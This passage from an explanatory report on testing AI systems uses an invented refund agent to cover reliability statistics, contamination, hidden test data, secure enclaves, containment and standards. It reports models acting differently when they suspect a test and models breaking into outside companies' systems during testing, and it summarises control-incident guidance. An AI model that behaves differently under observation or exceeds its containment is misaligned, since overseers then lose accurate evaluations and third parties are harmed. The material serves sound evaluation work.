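The stricter measure changes the ranking only by swapping two pairs of neighbouring models, so a buyer who chose by single-try accuracy on this benchmark would nearly always choose the more consistent model too. The stricter measure is more useful for deciding whether even the best model is good enough to work unsupervised.

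The shop also shouldn't expect its agent to fail as often as these models did, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. On question families without pictures, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%. A single person answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try score. Nobody asked the same people to answer 16 times, so their consistency is unknown.

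Some models become more consistent when they reason for longer. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure rose from 63% at low effort to 81% at high effort, but Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. The shop would have to test whether longer reasoning is worth the extra cost for its own model.

The benchmark also suggests an improvement to the shop's consistency test, which uses 20 reworded versions of each of 50 cases. If the agent fails on one version, the shop can't tell whether the wording caused the failure or whether the agent would sometimes fail on any wording. Trying four wordings five times each would take the same 20 runs per case and distinguish between these two possibilities.

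### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent that doesn't know an answer can admit it or guess, and a confident guess is hard for a customer to spot. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this behaviour in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy.

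The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give a fully correct answer, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

In autumn 2026, the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right was 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it didn't get 21% right, its rate was roughly 57%.

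A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that refused every question would score zero. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while an invented model that knows half of the answers and has a rate of 4% would give 50 right and two wrong. The shop might prefer the invented model for questions about whether a heater is safe to use, where staff can take over and a wrong answer could start a fire. It would probably prefer Fable for questions about which saucepan is bigger.

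### How many trials does a rare failure need?

Suppose the shop wants evidence that the agent reveals another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The formula also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim if none of them fails.

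| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At 24p a conversation, 2,995 trials would cost about £720, so the shop can easily afford the third row. Testing can't support claims much stronger than this. A tester would have to run a system for about 340,000 years without a catastrophe to show from trials alone that it meets aviation's target of one catastrophe in a billion hours. Engineers in fields with such targets also have to rely on analysis of the design.

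If one trial fails, the shop would need about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. It should decide beforehand how many trials to run and what to do after a failure, because a team that keeps adding trials until the results look good will eventually pass some agents that don't meet the standard.

Good agents can also fail the test. If an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the rate the shop allows, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. A shop that doesn't calculate it before testing may reject an agent that was good enough.

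The plan's consistency requirement of at least 19 right decisions in 20 tries at each of 50 cases has the same problem. An agent that is right 98% of the time on every case would still fall short on about three cases by chance. The shop could allow for this by accepting a few cases below the limit and retesting those with fresh tries.

At these rates, the grader's mistakes matter too. A grader that wrongly fails 1 answer in 100 would report about 30 failures in 2,995 perfect conversations.

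### Accuracy on this test, and on others like it

A score of 90% on 200 conversations can describe just those 200 or all the similar conversations the shop might have. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". It argues that evaluators often fail to say which one they mean, and so give the wrong margin of error.

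Results vary partly because some cases are harder than others, and partly because an agent may get different results on repeated tries at the same case. If B is the variance between cases and W is the average variance within a case, then with n cases and k tries at each, the standard error of generalized accuracy is the square root of B/n + W/(nk). For benchmark accuracy, the B/n term disappears because the cases are fixed.

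For the steady agent, B is 0.09 and W is zero. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90% on every run. But its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 4 points either way, because a different 200 cases might include more gifts. The shop can reduce that uncertainty only by adding new cases, not by repeating the same 200. For the erratic agent, B is zero and W is 0.09, so trying each case five times would cut the margin from 4 points to just under 2.

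Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which is already widely used in other sciences. This method assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and that the questions are a random draw from a larger population. The evaluator estimates abilities and difficulties together, using every AI model's answers to every question.

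The method was tested on 22 models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions held, its estimates of accuracy were similar to those of simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. Some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed benchmark, but the results were too uncertain to show that they would also differ on the wider set of questions.

The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated trials of the same question. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On the first set, which involved reading small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, which involved judging whether arguments are logically valid, they were less consistent on each question. The averages alone don't show this difference in reliability.

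Mixed models require more assumptions than a simple average, though they provide ways to check some of those assumptions. For a shop with one agent and 200 cases, the standard-error formula above is probably enough. An evaluation body that runs 20 refund agents on the same cases would gain more from a mixed model, since it could also identify unusually hard cases and check them for mistakes.

### What the official guidance recommends

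NIST's security-focused testing centre published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the guide is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI. The guide covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The public could comment until 31 March, and the centre's notices don't include a final version.

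Several of its practices concern repeated trials. Evaluators choose how many times to run each test item and record the choice. Their margin of error accounts for both the randomness of the model's answers and the choice of test items. They consider publishing results for each item as well as the total, and they limit their claims to what the test can support.

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), some of the same researchers argue that the draft doesn't go far enough because it treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make reliability a separate objective, with repeated runs and reworded instructions as a standard part of any test. They also want evaluators to state whether a person will check the system's work, because a 90% success rate may be good enough for an agent that assists a person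 but not for one that replaces them.

The argument seems right for agents that act without supervision. It is less convincing as a rule for every benchmark, because a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more tries and more cases. For the steady agent, repeating the same 200 cases five times would have wasted money. A small pilot with a few tries at each case would show whether the shop needs more tries or more cases.

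The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2026 it published a short consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should state their objective before testing, report estimates of uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that a test's purpose should determine whether it aims for best-case performance or performance in expected use. They left open what evaluators should prioritise when money is short.

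The network's longer guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It recommends several trials per item and a power analysis, like the 22% calculation above, to choose the number of items. Evaluators should also use separate items for adjusting prompts and for the final score, so that nobody tunes the agent to the items it is scored on.

The July guide covers automated tests of models but not agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says network members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. For now, someone testing a refund agent has to combine the network's statistics with the Princeton metrics.

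### When the calculations mislead

The figure of 2,995 assumes that trials are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the shop makes 3,000 trials by rewording 300 cases ten times each. If the agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so they add less evidence than nine new cases would.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation between 0 and 1. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is the total number of trials divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per case and r is the correlation. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within families of questions for their top 12 models. At those values, the shop's 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 1,100 to 1,700 independent ones. A run with no failures would then support a claim of at most roughly 2 or 3 failures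 in 1,000, instead of 1.

Using a second model as a check may also help less than expected, because different models often fail the same question. In one question family of Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they had little trouble with the other three.

The mix of test cases may also differ from real use. Suppose the agent is right on 99% of ordinary returns and 80% of gifts. If half of the test cases are gifts, it scores 89.5%. If gifts make up 5% of real requests, its actual accuracy will be about 98%. In January, gifts might make up 40% of requests, and accuracy would fall to about 91%. The shop can correct for this by weighting each category by its share of real traffic, but only for categories it has thought to test.

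The hardest assumption to check is that the agent behaves the same in a test as with customers. NAAIMES warns that models may change their behaviour when something in the input suggests a test. Some models mention this suspicion in their written reasoning, but a model that doesn't mention it may still suspect a test. Measuring this unspoken awareness is an unsolved research problem.

More trials measure the agent's behaviour in tests more precisely, but they don't show whether it behaves the same way with real customers. The shop can at least remove obvious signs of a test, such as customers called "Test User" or order numbers that all start with 000, and base its cases on real messages with the personal details changed. It can also run the same cases with and without these signs. If the agent refuses late refunds more often when the customer is called "Test User", the shop should expect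 more wrong refunds after launch than in testing, and should monitor for them.

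## Setting up the test environment, access and hidden test data

Even a realistic test case is of little use if the model has already seen it and its answer, so an evaluation body has to decide before a test who may see the questions. It also has to decide how much of the system its testers can examine, how closely the test should resemble real use, and how to stop the system from affecting anything outside the test.

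### How test questions leak

Contamination occurs when test questions enter a model's training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to a student glimpsing the exam paper in advance. It often happens by accident, for example when someone posts a benchmark online with its answers and a developer later collects them with other web text without noticing.

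*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites two studies of benchmark contamination. One found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. The other found that contamination raises scores more when the model is larger and when more of the test has leaked.

A tester can look for contamination by withholding some test questions. Suppose the shop writes 200 refund cases and publishes a random 100 of them. (The shop's figures are invented, as before.) A year later, an agent scores 96% on the published cases and 88% on the unpublished ones. Chance could produce a gap of up to about 7.5 points, so this eight-point gap is only weak evidence of a leak. The shop should still rely on the 88%.

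Scores can be inflated even when the test data is secret. Trask and colleagues also cite a developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. If 27 agents each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best score among them on 200 cases would be about 94% by chance.

### NIST's hidden test data

AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the platform that NIST opened in July 2026 to grade models on unpublished data, addresses both problems. According to NIST's road map (2026), organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider supplies an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST protects the data and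 models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive but not secret material.

AITE began with three tasks, all involving images. The table includes the scores (lower is better) of the one example model that NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed in mid-August.

| Field | What the model does | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Judges whether a measurement shows one quantum dot (a tiny trap for electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
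| Genomics | Decides whether software has correctly identified all the listed variants in a stretch of DNA | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decides whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The example model, an open model from autumn 2025, did slightly worse on genomics than tossing a coin, which would average 0.5. The interval around its public-safety score is wide, so another model that scored 0.05 would not clearly be better. NIST doesn't appear to have published any outside developer's results since testing opened in August.

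NIST plans to post the results of every system submitted, along with the name of the organisation that entered it, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. A developer that entered 27 versions therefore couldn't reveal only its best result. The leaderboard will also give a measure of uncertainty for each score.

The road map has four phases but no dates for the later ones. In the current phase, NIST accepts very few outside tests and models while it learns how to work with other organisations. It will then accept a small number, with more varied tasks, and later a large number. The last phase is open-ended growth, and NIST eventually wants hundreds of fully automated tests.

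Models go into a single queue, but in the early phases NIST chooses data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much difference the tests would make. A single shop offering its refund conversations probably wouldn't be chosen, but a retail association with data from fifty shops might be. NIST also warns that, with so few datasets in use, the results don't predict performance on new data and tasks.

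### Should outsiders be able to see the questions?

Hidden questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The Princeton researchers could read the tasks in τ-bench, so they could drop the faulty ones. If half of a hidden test's reference answers on gifts were wrong, a developer would see only a low score.

Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the American centre, wants it to publish some of its tests. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), he draws on cryptography to answer the objection that publication helps people to evade a test. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them partly for that reason.

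Taylor's comparison with encryption supports publishing test methods more than test questions. Someone who knows a public encryption algorithm still can't decrypt a message without the secret key, and the questions are the closest thing an AI test has to a key. Taylor's other example, mathematical proofs that anyone can check by computer, is a stronger argument for openness. A model can't memorise the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so publishing the problem does little harm.

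For most tests, an evaluation body can publish the marking program, the rules for writing cases and a few sample cases, and keep the other cases hidden. It can let an independent reviewer read the hidden cases in confidence. After each round, it can retire some of them and publish them so that outsiders can check whether the old scores were fair. The body then has to pay someone to write new cases every year.

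### What testers can learn at each level of access

A developer that runs its own model can read every hidden test question sent through its public interface, even if it has promised not to keep them. Trask and colleagues argue that contracts and promises not to log prompts can't rule out the questions accidentally leaking into later training.

The public interface also limits what a tester can learn.

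| Access | What a tester can do | What usually remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send messages and read replies, as a customer would | Why the system failed |
| Logs and documentation | Follow each tool call, and check the version, instructions and known limits | Whether the records are complete |
| Model internals | Examine or change the model's internal signals, and repeat a run exactly | What many of the signals mean |

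If the refund agent gives out a stranger's address, a tester can see the leak through the interface, and the logs may show that the agent opened the wrong order. The shop needs no further access to fix the problem. But a tester who suspects that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test may need access to its internals, because the model's output might never mention the test.

Trask and colleagues list several methods that need access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A tester can look for patterns in the model's internal activity, alter them to see whether its behaviour changes, or measure the probability the model assigns to each piece of a text. These probabilities can help detect contamination, because models often assign unusually high probabilities to text they have memorised.

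Outsiders can sometimes examine training data without reading it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how the non-profit ran a test on an unpublished dataset held by EleutherAI, an AI research group, without exposing its contents.

Even a tester with the right kind of access may not have enough of it. Evaluators told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection with a usage limit.

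For the refund agent, the shop wants 2,995 trials to support its claim about rare data leaks. Each conversation takes about 20 requests to the model, so the test needs roughly 60,000 requests. At a limit of 60 requests a minute, that takes about 17 hours. If four testers share the limit equally, the same test takes nearly three days, more than half of a five-day window. A tester should therefore ask about usage limits before choosing the number of trials.

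### Testing when neither side will share

Until recently, either the evaluator had to show its questions to the developer, or the developer had to give the evaluator its model. Developers rarely share their models, because the weights are expensive to produce and may be dangerous if misused.

In March 2026, the American centre agreed to research this problem with OpenMined (CAISI 2026, published under the centre's old name). The agreement covers evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. The centre expects the work to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring effects such as higher productivity.

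OpenMined's pilots with other partners show how such a test can work. They use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The method that Trask and colleagues describe goes roughly like this:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents an enclave and starts it with software that both can inspect. Renting it gives that party no special power except to switch it off.
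2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects, and stops if they differ.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both over encrypted connections. No code runs until both sides approve it.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

Each side may also want to hide part of its code. The software allows this if the hidden part uses only approved functions that can't send data out.

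The first trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret test data. Anthropic and the UK institute took 28 minutes to agree on and run the test, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. Computation took only 71 seconds of that, so most of the time went to getting people to approve each step.

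Google announced the first pilots with real confidential data on 27 August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore AISI tested it with its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The protection adds less than 5% to the computing time.

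This still requires some trust. The chip maker and the company that owns the computers could break the protection together, and anyone who found a serious flaw in the chip or the software could break it too. In these pilots Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the chip makers wouldn't help Google read the prompts. That seems reasonable for most benchmarks, but an organisation with secret test questions about weapons might prefer a cloud that the model's owner doesn't run.

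If only total scores leave the enclave, evaluators cannot read the failed responses to find out what went wrong or whether the marking was fair. The method is also harder to use for agents, since an agent that needs the web or a shop's database has to exchange data with the outside. For now, it works best for tests with a fixed list of secret questions.

### Making the test realistic: NIST's ARIA pilot

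Even a secret list of questions can't show how people will use a system. NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), whose meal planner scores appeared earlier, combines model testing (with set prompts), red teaming and field testing (in ordinary use) (*ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan*, 2024).

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for more serious ones. For example, it used an application that had to avoid television spoilers in place of one guarding private information, and a travel planner in place of any system that might confidently state something false.

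*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enrol in the red team, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in September and October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues argue that developers' own red teams often lack variety and look for harms the developers have already thought of. The field test had only 19 participants, according to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025).

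Seven annotators then marked 508 conversations. Even with simple rules, they often couldn't tell whether an application had broken one. In the judgements that NIST (2025) had not calibrated, they found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times, and were undecided 111 times. An evaluation body should therefore decide in advance how to count undecided cases.

Users and annotators also disagreed. In the field test of the travel planner, users' answers gave a risk score of 1.67 out of 10, while annotators' marks gave 3.06. For television spoilers, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58 from annotators. Perhaps people notice a spoiler at once but can't easily tell when a travel planner has invented a landmark. With 19 field testers, the differences could also be partly due to chance.

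NIST combined all these results in a measurement tree. Individual data points are at the bottom, and each level summarises the one below until a single score remains at the top. The upper part of the travel planner's tree works like this:

| Type of test | Annotators | Users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | None | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |

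Each combined score is the average of the annotators' and users' scores. At the top of the tree, NIST's rule of taking the worst score gives 2.88, whereas an average would give 1.99. Readers can use the tree to see that choice and trace a bad score to its cause.

Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that building a good tree may take deep knowledge of the subject. Trees also lack good ways to show uncertainty, so for now they are better for describing one system than for comparing several. The pilot's main contribution is probably its design, which the shop could copy on a small scale. The shop could run its 200 scripted conversations, let ten people try to cheat the agent, and then ask twenty employees to return something they had really bought.

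A testing body should record the set-up of every test it runs, such as the time limits and available tools. In joint tests of agents by several governments, UK AISI noted that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

### What a test costs to run

For a product like the refund agent, people cost more than computers. An invented budget might look like this:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
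|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy of the shop's systems | 10 days at £400 | £4,000 |
| Writing and checking 300 cases | 100 hours at £30 | £3,000 |
| Running 3,000 conversations | 24p each | £720 |
| Checking 300 marks by hand | 25 hours at £30 | £750 |
| Field test | 20 people at £50 | £1,000 |
| Total | | £9,470 |

Running the agent accounts for only 8% of the total. The shop can reuse the copy and most of the cases, so a second round would be much cheaper.

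Evaluators told Axios that the harder security benchmarks needed to test the most advanced models use so much computing power that building them is becoming too expensive. Some evaluators can't get enough computing power at any price. The test questions can be expensive too. A client asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a benchmark in which models attack serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the firm would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

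Ten flaws would therefore cost between $500,000 and $1 million, or 5% to 10% of the American centre's annual budget. Each might also stop being useful as soon as the software's maker fixed it. When Canal raised the problem, one developer replied that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the evaluator money but shift the risk to everyone whose software the model examined.

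### Containing the system under test

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had got into other companies' systems during testing. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Taylor, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the event to its own testing.

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on preventing and handling such events. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident.

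Suppose the refund agent emails a real courier during a test, although its instructions confine it to the test copy. That could be a control incident. If a tester had planted text ordering it to send the email, the agencies would count the action as instructed, and it would be a security failure instead. The two problems need different remedies, since a filter for planted instructions would not stop an agent that exceeds its task unprompted.

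The guidance has ten voluntary practices in five stages. The right-hand column applies them to the shop.

| Stage | Practices | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready | Use a fake payment system and rehearse a shutdown |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors | Raise an alarm at any attempt to contact an outside address, and test the alarm |
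| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; stop the activity | Save the logs and stop every running conversation |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Close the gap and try to get through it again |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly | Call the courier the same day, and report anything serious |

The agencies give their most detailed technical advice for the first stage. Testers should give an agent only the access its task requires, tell it clearly where the task ends, and use computers that they discard afterwards. Any network connection should go through a monitored gateway, preferably to a short list of approved addresses. Testers should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, so telling an agent to stay inside the test is not enough.

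Organisations should also open a channel through which outsiders can report strange activity. Hugging Face's experience suggests that the victim may notice the activity first, and can't tell the tester if it doesn't know who is testing. An evaluation body could also record which test used which outgoing connection, so that it can answer such a report within minutes.

The ten practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to the paper, they matter most for unreleased models and models with weakened safeguards. A shop testing a refund agent doesn't need all ten in full, but a fake payment system and a working off switch are cheap, and without them the shop could send real money to invented customers.

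Containment can make a test less realistic. An agent that can reach only five approved addresses may behave differently from one with access to the whole web, and may be more likely to realise it is being tested. Testers can build copies of the websites and services the agent needs, but good copies take time to build. For a model with strong hacking skills, the loss of realism seems worth accepting, because testing it without containment puts people at risk who never agreed to take part.

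No one can guarantee that a test environment will contain the model being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build an environment that can contain something much smarter than its builder. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or a company's internal tests. If so, an evaluation body that first sees a model shortly before release would be too late to prevent some of that harm.

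Responsibility for handling AI incidents is also unsettled. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, before the summer's disclosures, with more than 400 participants. The future work listed in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes clarifying what developers, deployers and users each have to do, and how they should collect evidence and share information. The shop and its testing firm can settle this for their own test by agreeing in writing who may stop the test, who keeps the logs, and who calls the courier.

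## Checking the testers through standards, accreditation and comparison between laboratories

Suppose a laboratory reports that the shop's refund agent made the right decision in 82% of its test cases (still an invented figure). The shop can't easily check that number without repeating the whole test. Older industries solve this problem by having one organisation check the laboratory and another check that organisation.

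### From a written standard to an accepted result

A standard is a document, agreed by consensus, that sets out how to do something, such as test a kettle for the risk of electric shock. A laboratory runs the test, and an accreditation body sends assessors to check whether the laboratory is competent. Accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another, so a government that trusts its own accreditor has grounds to accept reports from abroad. A kettle maker may then be able to test once and sell in several countries.

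The main standards come from two international organisations, ISO and IEC, which publish many of them jointly.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Competent staff, suitable methods, records and uncertainty | The laboratory can show how it arrived at 82% |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Impartiality, and a final decision by someone who didn't do the evaluation | A certifier decides whether the agent meets a published requirement |
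| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | Suitable test items, sound statistics and confidentiality | An organiser sends the same agent to five laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that build, provide or use AI | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | The shop has a procedure for approving changes to the agent |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations under 42001 | Auditors with enough knowledge of AI, and enough time for the audit | The auditor can tell whether the shop's procedure makes sense |

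ISO/IEC 17025 contains no AI tests. An accreditor assesses a laboratory only for a listed scope of work, so accreditation to test kettles is not evidence that a laboratory can test AI. Buyers should therefore check the scope as well as the accreditor's logo.

AI also lacks some of what is needed to certify a system against a standard. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the path from law to certification into five layers. For example, a law might require a system to be fair, and a standard might define fairness for that kind of system. Someone then has to write a procedure for measuring fairness and build the tools before a certifier can confirm the result. In their case studies, Agarwal and Nene found gaps that included a lack of standardised assessment procedures.

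### A certified management system is not a tested product

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor examined how an organisation manages AI and found that it met the standard. A company may advertise the certificate beside its product, so readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the product works.

The shop could appoint a manager for the agent, keep a risk register and hold an annual review, and still have an agent that wrongly grants six refunds in 100. It might even have recorded and accepted that error rate. A two-person company with no certificate could have a much better agent.

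The certificate is still useful because a test result applies only to the version tested, and a company that controls its changes is more likely to notice when it needs a new test. But a buyer should ask for the test report as well. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, should make auditors more competent, but their audits still won't test the product itself.

### Standards for testing AI

SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, writes most of the international AI standards. Two of its published standards are useful for narrow jobs. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the robustness of neural networks. The first could help the shop score the agent's choice between refunding and refusing, but not the accompanying explanation.

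NIST's March 2026 briefing, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, lists several projects that would go further. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing and includes two parts on red teaming. Project 25570 covers how to assess reliability, and 42007 covers schemes for assessing whether AI products conform to a standard.

The briefing also reports that NIST considers terminology and testing methods urgent and ready for standards, but thinks conformity assessment and test datasets need more scientific work first. If that is right, laboratories could soon agree on much of their vocabulary and some of their methods, while certificates for whole AI products would have to wait.

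### How NIST's zero drafts become standards

Writing a standard by consensus can take years, and the experts who have time for it may not include the people who use the technology. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot to address both problems. Before the formal process starts, NIST collects comments from anyone interested and writes a "zero draft", a proposal that is as complete as it can make it.

NIST first publishes a concept paper on the chosen topic, then a draft, and revises the draft after further comments. The draft on testing goes next to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If that committee proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, other countries' experts can rewrite the text, and NIST would then have no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

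The pilot covers two topics, documentation and testing. NIST published a full draft on the public documentation of models and datasets in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The draft on testing was still an outline at the end of July, sixteen months after the pilot began. The formal process comes after the drafts, so even the fast route is slow compared with the pace of model development.

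NIST's *Outline* (2025) draws a useful distinction between verification and validation. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Suppose the shop tells a supplier that the agent must refuse every refund after day 30. If the agent does so, it passes verification. But if the shop forgot to mention an exception for faulty goods, the agent fails validation, even though the supplier built what the shop ordered.

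### Europe's harmonised standards and the AI Act

In the European Union, a standard can have legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations, such as CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support a law. When the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard for that law. If a company follows it, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but then has to show that it is good enough.

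The Commission originally wanted these standards for the EU AI Act by the end of April 2025, but the standards organisations missed that deadline. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a direct substitute, because it covers how an organisation manages its own aims and risks, while the Act sets requirements for particular products.

The Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells or starts to use a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved, especially if the provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for those products.

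Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready. The new dates would be 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies can plan around these dates, but it is safer to check the amended law before booking an assessment.

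A refund agent would normally fall outside all this. Agarwal and Nene explain that the Act classes chatbots as limited-risk, with transparency duties such as telling customers they are talking to a machine. The developer of the underlying model may have to evaluate it under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act does not provide the shop with a certificate that refunds will be correct.

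### What happened when governments validated cryptographic modules

Since 1995, the United States and Canada have run a programme much like the one some people want for AI. It validates cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and protects the keys. American federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use validated modules.

A vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module against a government standard, currently FIPS 140-3. The laboratory sends its report to the programme, where staff from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review it and question the laboratory. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate and add the module to a public list.

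The programme had issued about 5,000 certificates by 2025, so the arrangement can work on a large scale. A small agency with no cryptographers can look a product up on the list. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, but the government reviews every report, which should limit the laboratory's temptation to be lenient.

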